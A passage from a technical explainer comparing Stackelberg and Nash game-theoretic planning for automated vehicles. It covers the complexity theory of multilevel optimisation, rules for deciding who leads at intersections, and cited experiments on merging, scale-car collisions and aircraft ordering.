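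$$u = \frac{x + \sqrt{x^2 + 2\rho}}{2},$$

and gradually reduces the parameter $\rho$ towards zero. Away from the kink, the higher derivatives then disappear. At the kink itself, the second derivative is $1/\sqrt{8\rho}$, which grows without limit. Ignoring the higher derivatives is therefore reasonable when a constraint is clearly on or off, but not when it is about to switch. A follower that has almost reached the minimum distance is in exactly that situation.

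With more constraints, a response can have many linear pieces. *Mathematical Program Networks* (Laine, 2024) treats Nash games, chains and mixtures of the two as networks of optimisation problems. The solution to a problem higher in the network must lie in the solution graphs of those below it, which pair every possible choice from above with the best responses to it. Khan and colleagues report that existing solvers for these networks allow only quadratic objectives and linear inequality constraints. Even then, the solvers have trouble with larger problems because they represent the allowed choices as collections of polytopes (flat-sided shapes in many dimensions) and have to keep refining them.

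### One leader with many followers

Most of the growth in computation for a leader-follower chain comes from the chain's depth. A designer can avoid that growth by having one car lead and all the others respond simultaneously, which keeps the game at two levels no matter how many cars there are.

With a short list of actions, the planner takes each leader action in turn and looks for a Nash equilibrium among the followers. For ten cars with five actions each, one sweep of iterated best response over the nine followers takes 45 cost evaluations, or 225 across all five leader actions. If the followers needed ten sweeps to settle for each leader action, the total would be 2,250 evaluations, compared with over 12 million for the chain. This saving depends on the sweeps converging, which they may not.

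For continuous trajectories, Fieni and colleagues formulate but don't solve a version in which the leader's problem contains every follower's KKT conditions. The leader needs only the first derivative of the followers' joint response. With five followers and 60 variables per car, this derivative is a matrix of $300 \times 60 = 18{,}000$ entries. In a six-car chain, the first car's conditions would involve the fifth derivative of the last car's response to the 300 variables of the cars ahead of it, which would have about 146 trillion entries if written out in full.

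A single leader still has a harder problem than a player in a Nash game. Its problem contains the two-state conditions for every collision constraint, including those between followers. Six cars form 15 pairs, which gives at least 150 collision constraints over ten steps. The followers may also have several equilibria for the same leader action, which might differ in who goes first, for example. The leader then has to assume which one they will choose. If a small change in the leader's plan makes one of these equilibria disappear, the followers' response can jump.

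Mixed arrangements fall in between. Khan and colleagues allow any arrangement in which each vehicle has at most one direct leader. Vehicles in different branches choose simultaneously, and the order of the derivatives depends on the length of the longest line of leaders and followers. The table shows this order for the four arrangements they tested in their merge and, for comparison, a single leader.

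| Order of play | Levels | Highest derivative of a response in vehicle 1's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| All four choose at once (Nash) | 1 | None |
| 1 leads 2, 3 and 4, which choose simultaneously (not tested) | 2 | First |
| 1 leads 2, and 2 leads 4; 3 chooses simultaneously with the convoy | 3 | Second |
| 1 leads 2 and 3, and 2 leads 4; 3 chooses simultaneously with 2 and 4 | 3 | Second |
| Chain: 1, then 3, then 2, then 4 | 4 | Third |

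The four-level chain produced the same merging order as the three-level arrangement in which vehicle 1 led vehicle 3. Making vehicle 1 the single leader of the other three vehicles would also let it commit before vehicle 3, and would need only first derivatives.

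## What has been proved about the difficulty of both problems

The growth in computation described so far comes from particular methods, and a better algorithm might avoid some of it. Complexity theory studies limits that apply to every algorithm. Its theorems support the idea that each added level makes a leader-follower problem harder. But when two players each choose from a list of actions and may randomise, the leader-follower solution is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium.

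### NP, the polynomial hierarchy and PPAD

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Theorists call a problem easy if a polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

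A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The P versus NP problem is whether any NP-complete problem has such an algorithm, and it was still open in December 2026. Fortnow, like most theorists, believes that none does.

Questions in NP ask whether there is something with a given property, and questions in coNP ask whether all things have it. Harder questions alternate between the two, such as whether there is a plan for car 1 that avoids a collision for all plans car 2 might choose. Naming a plan for car 1 doesn't settle this quickly, since car 2 may have an enormous number of plans. The polynomial hierarchy sorts questions by how many alternating "there is" and "for all" phrases they need. NP is the first level, $\Sigma_1^p$. "There is, for all" gives $\Sigma_2^p$, "there is, for all, there is"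 gives $\Sigma_3^p$, and so on. Nobody has proved that the levels differ, but theorists commonly assume they do, as *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (2024) notes. Under that assumption, a $\Sigma_2^p$-hard problem is strictly harder than anything in NP.

These classes don't suit the search for a Nash equilibrium in a finite game, because Nash proved that every such game has one. The difficulty is finding it. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Such a problem can be pictured as a search through a network of one-way streets, too large to draw, in which each junction has at most one street leading in and one leading out. The problem specifies a junction where a route starts. That route must end somewhere, and the task is to find its end or any other place where a route starts or ends. Following the route always works but may take exponentially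 many steps. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for them.

### What each level adds

Suppose each player chooses some numbers, every cost is a weighted sum of those numbers, and all constraints are linear inequalities. With one player this is linear programming, which is solvable in polynomial time. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether the first player in a chain can bring its cost down to a given target.

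| Levels | Difficulty | Form of the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polynomial time | |
| 2 | NP-complete | There is |
| 3 | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | There is, for all |
| 4 | $\Sigma_3^p$-complete | There is, for all, there is |
| $k$ | $\Sigma_{k-1}^p$-complete | $k-1$ alternating phrases |

*The polynomial hierarchy and a simple model for competitive analysis* (Jeroslow, 1985) proved that the problem is at least this hard. *Decision Problems in Multilevel Linear Programming* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2026) proved that it is no harder when followers break ties in favour of the players above them. Jeroslow's result holds even if only the last player has constraints, every variable lies between 0 and 1, and every coefficient is an integer no larger in absolute value than the number of variables. The difficulty therefore doesn't depend on large coefficients or on complicated constraints at every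 level.

Sugishita and Carvalho list two even narrower cases in which two-level problems remain NP-hard. In one, the follower wants exactly the opposite of what the leader wants, and in the other, the leader chooses only a single number.

### How a follower can encode logic

Suppose exactly one of cars A and B should go first. Let $x_A = 1$ mean that A goes first and $x_A = 0$ that it doesn't, and likewise for B. Two linear inequalities express the rule:

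$$x_A + x_B \ge 1, \qquad (1 - x_A) + (1 - x_B) \ge 1.$$

The first constraint requires at least one car to go first, and the second requires at least one car not to. But $x_A = x_B = 1/2$ satisfies both, and linear constraints alone cannot restrict the variables to integers.

A follower makes it possible to penalise them. Let the leader choose the $x$ values. For each one, the follower picks the largest $y_i$ that satisfies $y_i \le x_i$ and $y_i \le 1 - x_i$, so its response is

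$$y_i = \min(x_i,\ 1 - x_i).$$

This is zero only if $x_i$ is 0 or 1. If the leader's cost is the sum of the $y_i$, it is 1 when the leader chooses one half for each car and 0 when the leader lets A go first.

The same method works for any list of either-or conditions on any number of true-or-false variables. The leader can reach a cost of zero exactly when some assignment of the variables meets every condition. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, a standard NP-complete problem. A fast, exact solver for two-level linear problems could therefore solve every problem in NP quickly. *When Nash meets Stackelberg* (Carvalho, Dragotto and colleagues, 2019) uses nearly the same device in its proofs.

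A third level lets the chain express statements of the form "there is an $a$ such that the formula $F$ is true for all $b$". Player 1 sets the variables $a$ and wants $F$ to be true however player 2 sets the variables $b$. Suppose $F$ is false exactly when every condition in a list of either-or conditions holds. Player 3 turns each condition into a sum, so that "$a_1$ is true or $b_1$ is false" becomes $a_1 + (1 - b_1)$. It then picks the largest $s$ that is no greater than 1 or any of the sums. If every variable is 0 or 1, $s$ is 1 when $F$ is false and 0 when $F$ is true.

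Player 3 also sets the penalties for fractions as before. Player 1 minimises $s$ plus the penalties on $a$, and player 2 maximises $s$ minus twice the penalties on $b$. Neither can gain from using fractions, because rounding them changes $s$ by no more than the penalties it removes. Player 1's minimum is therefore 0 if some choice of $a$ makes $F$ true for all $b$, and 1 otherwise. Jeroslow's construction gives the same two values for any number of alternating phrases, using one more level than the formula has phrases.

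The third level also makes a proposed outcome harder to check. With two levels, a computer can check whether the follower's proposed response is optimal by solving the follower's linear program. With three, it has to confirm that player 2 has no better move once player 3 responds, which is itself a two-level problem.

### Lane choices, curved costs and shared constraints

Realistic followers can make the problem harder. *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* shows that two-level problems are already $\Sigma_2^p$-hard if the costs and constraints are polynomials. More generally, *Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems* (2020) explains that two-level problems are usually this hard when the follower's own problem can't be solved in polynomial time. Whole-number choices, such as which lane to take, can also make the problem harder.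 Sugishita and Carvalho extend their argument to linear chains in which some variables can only be 0 or 1, and find that problems with $k$ levels are then complete for $\Sigma_k^p$ instead of $\Sigma_{k-1}^p$.

The difficulty also depends on which player has to satisfy a shared constraint. In a companion paper, *Price of Coupling in Multilevel Linear Programming* (2026), Sugishita and Carvalho study linking constraints, which restrict a player's problem but involve the choices of players who move later. For example, the leader may be required to end up ten metres from its follower. With such constraints, deciding whether any outcome satisfies every level is NP-complete for two levels and moves up one class of the polynomial hierarchy with each further level. Without them, and if every variable is bounded, the question can be answered in polynomial time for up to four levels but is $\Sigma_4^p$-complete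 for five.

In the linear case, a designer can make a valid outcome easier to find in a short chain by requiring each car to keep clear only of the cars that committed before it. This requirement does not change how hard it is to decide whether the leader can reach a given cost.

### With one follower and a list of moves, leading is easier

In the race between an overtaking car and a blocking one, a rear car that commits to a side never gets past. If it instead commits to choosing each side with probability one half, and the front car has to pick a side before seeing the rear car's choice, the rear car gets past half the time. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) discusses such commitments to probabilities.

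Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to find the best one in polynomial time:

1. Pick one of the follower's moves and require it to be a best response to the leader's probabilities.
2. Find the probabilities that are best for the leader under that requirement.
3. Repeat this for the follower's other moves and keep the best result.

Step 2 is a linear program because all the expected costs are weighted sums of the leader's probabilities. In the go-or-yield game, let car 1 go with probability $p$. Car 2 is indifferent at $p = 0.3$, as in the mixed equilibrium, and prefers to yield when $p$ is higher. In that range, car 1's cost is $4 - 3p$, which reaches its minimum of 1 at $p = 1$. When $p \le 0.3$, going is a best response for car 2, and car 1's cost is $3 + 7p$, which is at least 3. Car 1 therefore commits to going.

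With five accelerations per car, the method solves five linear programs, each with five probabilities. Testing every commitment whose probabilities are whole percentages would take about 4.6 million trials.

Finding a mixed Nash equilibrium of the same kind of game is PPAD-complete. Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 2005 that the problem is PPAD-hard for three players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved it for two, and full papers by Daskalakis, Papadimitriou and Paul Goldberg and by Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng followed in 2009. Lemke-Howson, the best-known algorithm for two players, takes exponential time on some games. For three or more players, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, while finding an exact one is complete for a different class, FIXP.

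Finding an equilibrium with a particular property can be harder still. Conitzer notes that it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium in which a given move has a positive probability, or one in which the players' total payoff exceeds a threshold. A planner that selects the equilibrium with the least total delay must solve a problem of the second kind.

A Stackelberg solution is easier to find than a Nash equilibrium in these games, partly because it has to satisfy fewer conditions. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own move, but a Stackelberg solution requires this only of the follower because the leader has already committed to its move.

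The follower's response function, which the leader needs to know, is also simple when the follower has a short list of moves. It divides the leader's possible commitments into flat-sided regions, at most one for each move. In the logic example, by contrast, the follower's response to $n$ variables has $2^n$ linear pieces. Leader-follower problems are therefore not harder in general. They get harder with added levels, and they can be hard with only two levels if the players choose continuous variables under inequality constraints.

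This result has limited use on the road because another driver can see a car's moves but not the probabilities used to choose them. Without randomisation, both two-car problems are easy to solve, since a planner can check every combination of moves.

### More followers and more leaders

The computational advantage of having a leader disappears when a third player joins. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that computing a Stackelberg equilibrium is NP-hard for three players who commit in order. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) builds on this result and notes that the same proof shows that approximating the solution is also hard.

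Randomisation also causes this hardness. If the cars commit to definite moves, the computation for backward induction grows only roughly in proportion to the size of the cost table. But the table grows exponentially with the number of cars, so an algorithm that is polynomial in the size of its input can still be too slow for a planner.

The problem remains hard in the worst case when the followers choose simultaneously. Suppose one car leads two others, which then play a mixed Nash equilibrium. The leader's payoff is the sum of the followers' payoffs, and the followers choose the equilibrium that is best for the leader. Even if the leader has only one possible move, deciding whether its payoff can exceed a target means deciding whether the followers' game has an equilibrium with a high enough total payoff, which is NP-complete.

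Having several leaders can make the problem harder than NP. Carvalho and colleagues study leaders who choose simultaneously, each with its own followers, much like the first cars of two convoys that meet at a merge. They prove that deciding whether such a game has a pure equilibrium is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard, even with only two leaders, one follower each, linear problems for the followers and bounded choices for everyone. A mixed equilibrium always exists under these conditions. If one leader's choices are unbounded, however, deciding whether a mixed equilibrium exists is also $\Sigma_2^p$-hard.

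In this model, one leader's followers don't affect the other leader or its followers, which is unrealistic for convoys at a merge. But a more general game that allowed such effects would include this one as a special case, so it would be at least as hard.

Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is also provably $\Sigma_2^p$-hard in simultaneous games with no followers, if each player's problem is linear but includes whole-number choices. The question is whether there is a joint plan in which no player could lower its cost by changing only its own plan. Checking that no car could do better is easy if each car has five accelerations to choose from, or if each car's problem is convex. It can be very hard if a car chooses both its lane and its motion at every step.

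### What the theorems imply for driving

Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the leader's best plan in every two-level linear problem. Making the vehicles' motion and costs linear therefore isn't enough to make the problem easy. The fast solution for quadratic costs doesn't apply either, because it can't handle the inequality constraints that collision avoidance and road boundaries usually require. A planner that always finishes quickly will sometimes miss the leader's best plan, unless it handles only games whose structure makes them easier to solve.

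The theorems describe worst cases as the input grows, so they don't determine the solving time for a game of fixed size, such as a merge with four cars and ten time steps. A two-car game can also become a large problem if it has a long horizon and many constraints. The instances in the proofs encode logical formulas, and most merges probably look nothing like them. As Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity, P and NP could differ even though solvers work well on the problems people care about.

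Traffic involves either-or choices, such as whether to pass ahead of another car or behind it. Four cars crossing at one point form six pairs, so there are at most 64 combinations of these choices. Only 24 of those are consistent passing orders, few enough that a planner could check them all.

Most planners also look for something less than the global solution. In *Who Plays First?*, Hu, Dragotto and colleagues (2024) consider the global Stackelberg equilibrium of a game between several robots intractable in all but the simplest cases. They look instead for a local equilibrium, and prove that planning the robots' paths one after another produces one in a single pass if the robots affect each other only through collision penalties that are the same for both robots in each pair.

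Even checking whether a point is a local optimum of a two-level linear problem is coNP-hard, according to a proof by Vicente and colleagues that Sugishita and Carvalho cite. A solver may therefore stop at a point where the leader could still gain from a small change. Unless P equals NP, no fast test can detect every such case.

Nash planning can also be hard in the worst case when costs aren't convex. Suppose the logic example has no follower, and a single car has the cost $\sum_i x_i(1 - x_i)$. This cost is also zero only when every variable is 0 or 1, so finding the best plan for even one car is NP-hard. A Nash planner that had to guarantee a globally best response for every car would therefore have to solve an NP-hard problem.

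When cars have lane choices, asking whether a simultaneous game has a pure equilibrium is still a "there is, for all" question even with ten cars, because the test changes only one car's plan at a time. But in a ten-car leader-follower chain, deciding whether the first car can reach a given cost takes ten alternating "there is" and "for all" phrases.

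## Deciding who leads

A leader-follower planner needs an order of play before it can compute a solution, but in traffic there often isn't one. Two cars that reach an unmarked intersection together have no agreed leader. If their planners assume different roles, the cars may collide or wait for each other even if both planners solve their games correctly. Planners can take the roles from a fixed rule or infer them from how the other vehicles move. In some settings, a central system can announce an order to every vehicle.

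### How many orders there are

A chain of $N$ vehicles has $N!$ possible orders of play, and each order is a separate game. Four vehicles have 24 possible orders, or 75 possible arrangements if vehicles may also share a level and choose simultaneously.

A designer can instead choose a leader for each pair of vehicles. There are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs and two possible leaders for each, so there are $2^{N(N-1)/2}$ ways to assign the roles. Many of these assignments don't match any order of play. For example, if A leads B, B leads C and C leads A, none of the three can commit first. Each order of play determines a leader for every pair, and any two orders differ in the leader of at least one pair, so exactly $N!$ of the assignments match an order and the rest contain a cycle.

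| Vehicles | Orders of play | Pairs | Ways to assign roles pair by pair | Assignments with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 64 | 40 |
| 5 | 120 | 10 | 1,024 | 904 |
| 6 | 720 | 15 | 32,768 | 32,048 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 28 | 268,435,456 | 268,395,136 |

Picking a leader at random for each pair would produce a cycle 63% of the time with four vehicles and more than 99.9% of the time with eight. Sensible rules produce cycles much less often because they usually rank the vehicles by some quantity, such as distance.

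The vehicles also have to agree on who leads. Suppose four drivers each form their own opinion about who leads in each of their three pairs. These 12 opinions can combine in 4,096 ways. Both drivers in every pair agree in only 64 of them, and in only 24 do the roles also rank all four drivers from first to last.

### Rules that fix the roles

The simplest rule makes the automated car the leader. Zhang and colleagues note that most Stackelberg planners for merging follow this rule, although the reason isn't always clear, and that cars can switch roles on the road. When their own planner finds no Nash equilibrium, it takes the more cautious option, the Stackelberg solution with the automated car as follower.

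Other rules depend on position or timing. In the highway model of *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (2016), the controlled car leads, the two cars immediately behind it are the first and second followers, and all other vehicles count as part of the environment. For intersections, Hang, Huang and colleagues give the lead to whichever car will reach the conflict point first. Both rules give the planner a definite order, but the other drivers may not know or accept it.

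Li, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, turned the usual right-of-way rules into a procedure for choosing a leader in each pair:

1. If both vehicles are already in the intersection, the one closer to its exit leads.
2. Otherwise, the one closer to its entrance, or already past it, leads.
3. If the distances are too similar to tell apart and the vehicles come from neighbouring roads, the one on the right leads.
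4. If there is still no leader, a vehicle going straight leads one that is turning.

If four cars arrive at the same time from four different roads, each has another car on its right, so the leader-follower roles form a cycle. Li, Yao and colleagues warn that this can cause a deadlock, in which all the cars wait or get stuck in the middle.

Three cars can form a cycle even if they don't arrive together. Drivers can't judge distances exactly, so the procedure ignores small differences. Suppose it ignores anything up to 1 metre, and cars from the south, east and north are 10, 10.8 and 11.6 metres from the intersection. The south and east cars count as equally close, so the east car leads because it is on the right. The north car leads the east car for the same reason. But the south car is 1.6 metres closer than the north car, so it leads the north car and completes the cycle.

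The procedure can also leave a pair with no leader, as when two cars arrive together from opposite directions and both want to turn. Both cars then act as followers and drive cautiously.

A central system can reduce the number of roles it assigns by giving one to each approach road instead of each vehicle. *LIDSA* (2026) describes a language model that does this at intersections without signals. Any vehicle behind the first one on its road automatically follows, so the model assigns at most four roles at a four-way intersection, however many cars are waiting.

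### When the drivers assume different roles

Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020), in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, define a conflict as a case in which two players arrive at different equilibria because they disagree about who leads. They simulated two cars driving side by side. Car 1 tried to move into car 2's lane, either ahead of car 2 or behind it, and car 2 could keep going or yield. The cars started up to 6.9 metres apart along the road and had 10 seconds to finish. Runs that failed or ended in a collision counted as 10 seconds.

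The cars took 6.25 seconds on average when both treated car 1 as the leader, and 4.87 seconds when both treated car 2 as the leader. When each car assumed it was the leader, the average was 9.89 seconds, because the cars almost always failed to finish safely. When each assumed it was the follower, both kept making room and neither finished, so the average was 10 seconds. Even when the cars agreed on the leader, they could collide if car 2 started ahead and car 1 still tried to merge in front.

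Geary and colleagues see two ways to prevent a conflict. The cars can negotiate their roles beforehand, or the designer can choose rewards that lead to the same outcome whoever leads. They take the second approach by making each driver care about the other's reward. Suppose the car that goes first gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0. Driver $i$ has an altruism level $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1, and weights its own reward by $1-\alpha_i$ and the other driver's by $\alpha_i$. It prefers to go first if $\alpha_i$ is below one half. Two drivers conflict if both levels are below one half or both are above it, which happens half the time if the levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

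In a refined version, each driver also takes the other's altruism into account. Driver 1 then prefers to go first if

$$1 - \alpha_1 > \alpha_1 (1 - \alpha_2),$$

and the condition for driver 2 is the same with the numbers swapped. Conflicts fall to 39% of pairs. The two drivers never both prefer to yield, but if they are equally altruistic, both always prefer to go first, since $1-\alpha$ is greater than $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for any $\alpha$ below 1. Two automated cars with the same software and settings would therefore always conflict in this example, however considerate the settings were.

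### Two leaders, two followers and a tie

Kataria and colleagues tested conflicting roles on one-tenth-scale cars. Their Stackelberg controller has a switch that sets whether its own car leads or follows, so they could give the two cars matching or conflicting roles. They also simulated every role assignment except two followers. The cars' onboard computers chose a new acceleration 100 times a second. In the hardware tests below, both cars started from rest 1 metre from the intersection, except in the uneven Nash case, where one car started 1.2 metres away.

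| Controllers | What the physical cars did | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, equal distances | Both yielded and remained stopped | 0.037 ms |
| Nash, one car 20 cm closer | One car went first | 0.047 ms |
| One leader and one follower | The leader went and the follower yielded | 0.277 ms |
| Two leaders | The cars collided | 0.278 ms |
| Two followers | Both yielded | 0.278 ms |

Matching roles resolved the tie that left the Nash cars at a standstill. The Nash cars also remained stopped on real hardware, even though small delays and sensor errors might be expected to break the symmetry.

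The leader could still yield, and it did so when the other car held a constant speed because the predicted collision penalty was too high. In the two-leader test, each controller probably kept predicting that the other car would brake until it was too late to stop.

In Kataria and colleagues' simulation of the two-leader case, the centres of the two cars came within 0.023 metres of each other. A one-tenth-scale car is tens of centimetres long, so the cars would have overlapped. In the other eight simulated cases, the centres were never closer than 1.26 metres. They nevertheless describe the two-leader case as "safely resolved" in simulation, with one car yielding to the other, and attribute the collision on hardware to errors in the cars' estimates of their positions and speeds. The hardware test seems instead to have reproduced a collision already present in the simulation. This makes estimation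 errors a less likely cause and strengthens the case that two leaders are dangerous even when they know exactly where both cars are.

With two vehicles, the Stackelberg controller took about 0.28 milliseconds per decision on average, and the Nash controller took about 0.04. Both were fast enough, since the slowest decision in any test took 0.76 milliseconds and the cars had 10 milliseconds for each one. Most of the sevenfold difference probably comes from how the two programs were written and compiled, because the two methods need almost the same amount of computation. We therefore can't infer much from it about how either method would scale to more vehicles.

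### Inferring roles from motion

Human drivers seem to decide whether to lead or follow partly based on what they believe about the other driver. Geary and colleagues asked 11 people to change lanes in a simulator, and told them before each run how the automated car's driving would compare with their own. The car drove the same way every time. People who expected it to be more aggressive than themselves consistently merged behind it, and those who expected it to be less aggressive merged ahead.

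A planner can estimate whether a driver will lead or follow from how the vehicle moves. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system that does this, the Leader-Follower Game Controller, designed for a car that has to merge before its lane ends. The controller treats each nearby vehicle on the highway as either a leader, whose driver intends to proceed, or a follower, whose driver intends to yield.

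These roles differ somewhat from those in a standard Stackelberg game. Drivers react with a delay, so a follower can't see the leader's move before choosing its own. It picks the plan with the best worst-case outcome across the leader's possible moves. The leader predicts that plan and chooses its best response. Because the follower's plan doesn't change with the leader's actual move, the leader doesn't need to compute a follower response to each move it could make.

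The controller starts with a probability of 50% for each role. At every step, it predicts where the other vehicle would be if it were a leader and if it were a follower, then compares both predictions with what happened. Let $r_\sigma$ be the prediction error under role $\sigma$. The new probability is

$$P_t(\sigma) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(r_\sigma)\,P_{t-1}(\sigma)}{\mathcal{N}(r_{\text{leader}})\,P_{t-1}(\text{leader}) + \mathcal{N}(r_{\text{follower}})\,P_{t-1}(\text{follower})},$$

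where $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell curve centred on zero, so a role gains probability when its prediction was closer.

For example, suppose the controller looks only at speed and allows for errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second. It predicts that a leader would be driving at 20.5 metres per second and a follower at 19, and it observes 20. The observed speed is one standard deviation from the leader's predicted speed and two from the follower's, which raises the probability that the driver is a leader from 50% to 82%. A second observation with the same errors raises it to 95%.

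The merging car chooses from 162 trajectories, some of which begin a lane change and then abandon it. It picks the one with the highest expected reward among those with at least a 90% probability of being safe. If merging now would be safe only if the vehicle behind yields, the estimated probability that it yields must be at least 90%. With several vehicles, the controller adds the probabilities that each will not yield. If the merge depends on two vehicles both yielding, and each has an estimated 94% probability of doing so, the total is 12%. This exceeds the 10% limit, so the car has to wait.

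With two possible roles each, three other vehicles have 8 combinations of roles, and ten have 1,024. Liu, Li and colleagues avoid this growth by keeping a separate probability for each vehicle's role and predicting its motion in a two-player game with the merging car. Three vehicles then need 6 predictions for each plan, and ten need 20. These two-player games leave out how the other vehicles affect each other. If the first car brakes to open a gap, the one behind it has to brake as well, whatever role its driver intended.

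Liu, Li and colleagues first tested the controller with simulated leaders and followers. It identified the roles of three vehicles from their motion and chose a suitable gap, such as the one between a leader and the follower behind it. It also merged successfully among vehicles controlled by a standard car-following model instead of the leader-follower game.

The controller then replaced 198 merging drivers in half an hour of recorded rush-hour traffic on US Highway 101. It merged successfully 193 times, failed to merge 4 times and collided once. Decisions took 0.26 seconds on average. The failures mostly happened when the controller's estimate of the other drivers' intentions remained uncertain or when the traffic left no safe gap.

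The recorded vehicles couldn't respond to the controller, which made the test harder in one way, because none of them would brake for it. But some had probably made room for the human driver it replaced, and that gap remained in the recording. The test is therefore good evidence that the controller can find gaps in real traffic, but it can't show how drivers would respond to the controller's attempts to merge.

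### Persuading a driver to change roles

The Leader-Follower Game Controller assumes that drivers keep their roles throughout a merge. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) lets the roles change, so the automated car can try to influence them. In this model, the human driver also estimates the automated car's role and tends to adopt the opposite one. If the automated car drives as though it will go first, a driver who had planned to lead may decide to follow.

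The planner divides its five-second horizon into two stages. In the first, the human may be a leader or a follower. At the start of the second, the human may switch roles after seeing what the automated car did. This gives four branches for one driver. Three drivers would have 64 joint branches, and seven would have 16,384. Each further chance to switch would double the branches per driver, which would multiply the joint total for three drivers by eight.

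He and colleagues simulated an automated car and a human driver approaching an intersection, where whoever reached the line first had the right of way. In a baseline test, both cars estimated each other's roles but neither tried to persuade the other, and the automated car never went first if the human started as a leader. The table shows how often it went first with the persuasive planner in 1,000 simulated runs per row.

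| Driver's first role | Driver's actual chance of switching | Planner's estimate of that chance | Automated car goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Leader | 30% | 100% | 78.1% |
| Leader | 100% | 98% | 78.9% |
| Leader | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| Follower | 100% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Follower | 100% | 95% | 38.9% |
| Follower | 100% | 70% | 1.2% |

The planner estimates how likely a driver is to switch roles after deciding that the other role fits better. Lowering this estimate from 98% to 95% made the planner stop trying to persuade leaders altogether, although the drivers hadn't changed. He and colleagues trace this to the safety requirement, which allows a 2% risk of the cars getting too close. A plan that fails whenever the driver refuses to switch is acceptable if the planner puts the chance of refusal at 2%, but not at 5%.

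A planner that wrongly assumed every driver would switch still went first 78% of the time when the true chance of switching was 30%. This is probably because the simulated drivers had repeated opportunities to switch. With a 30% chance each time, 97% of drivers would have switched after ten opportunities.

None of these runs ended in a collision, but all the drivers followed the model that the planner used to predict them. The results show that an overconfident planner can get its way more often than a cautious one. If a real driver refused to give way, a planner that was wrongly certain would count the risk as zero, which would defeat the safety requirement.

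### Letting a regulator choose the order

If a central authority can tell every vehicle its place in the order, the vehicles no longer have to guess who leads. With $N$ vehicles, the authority still has to choose among $N!$ orders. Hu and colleagues developed an algorithm, Branch and Play, that looks for the order with the lowest total cost to all the players.

It works with partial orders, which specify who goes first, or who goes first and second, and leave the rest open:

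1. Start with partial orders that specify only the leader.
2. Pick one and plan a path for each vehicle in it, in order, with each avoiding those before it. This is sequential trajectory planning.
3. Plan paths for the remaining vehicles so that they avoid the vehicles already placed but ignore each other. Add up everyone's costs. Since some vehicles are ignoring possible collisions, the total should be a lower bound on the cost of every full order that begins this way.
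4. If none of the paths collide, the plan is valid for every way of completing the order. Keep it if it is the best so far.
5. Discard every partial order whose lower bound is higher than the cost of the best valid plan.
6. If some paths do collide, extend the partial order by each possible next vehicle, and repeat from step 2 until no partial orders are left.

Suppose the algorithm must find the order of three aircraft, A, B and C, that minimizes their total delay. With A first, the paths of B and C don't collide and the total delay is 4 minutes, so this plan is valid for both orders that start with A. With B first, the delay is at least 5 minutes, so the algorithm discards both orders that start with B. With C first, the delay is at least 3 minutes, but the paths of A and B collide, so the algorithm tries both remaining orders. C, A, B gives a delay of 6 minutes, and C, B, A gives 3.5 minutes,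 which makes it the best order.

That took five rounds of planning instead of six, which is a small saving. But with eight aircraft, ruling out one aircraft as leader eliminates 5,040 orders.

The algorithm also saves time when the paths of two unplaced vehicles don't collide. Placing those vehicles one after the other gives the same result in either order, so the algorithm needs to explore only one order. In simulations with aircraft, this roughly halved the average computing time.

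In the worst case, the number of steps still grows as $N!$, because every partial order might have a promising lower bound and a collision. Hu and colleagues found that this rarely happened. The algorithm is guaranteed to find the best order only if its planner always finds the best path for each vehicle. The fast planner they used finds only locally good paths, so a partial order can look worse than some of the full orders that begin with it, and the algorithm may then discard a good solution.

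Hu and colleagues simulated 4, 5 and 6 aircraft on collision courses, with 100 trials for each number of aircraft. They compared Branch and Play with serving aircraft in order of arrival, serving them in a random order, and a Nash solver that used no order. The table shows how often the last aircraft took more than 55 seconds to reach its destination.

| Aircraft | Branch and Play | First come, first served | Random order | Nash |
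|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 36% |
| 5 | 1% | 6% | 2% | 64% |
| 6 | 2% | 9% | 20% | 96% |

With six aircraft, the last one arrived after an average of 22 seconds with Branch and Play, 34 seconds with a random order and 51 seconds with the Nash solver.

A central regulator gave the aircraft in the other three groups a common order but gave the Nash group none, so these results don't show that Nash planning is worse in traffic. Even a random order cut timeouts among six aircraft from 96% to 20%, so most of the improvement came from having any shared order. A fairer comparison would let the regulator choose one of the Nash equilibria and tell every aircraft to play it. The trials also took place in open airspace, whereas cars have to stay in their lanes but can stop and wait. Most roads have no controller who can tell every driver when to go.

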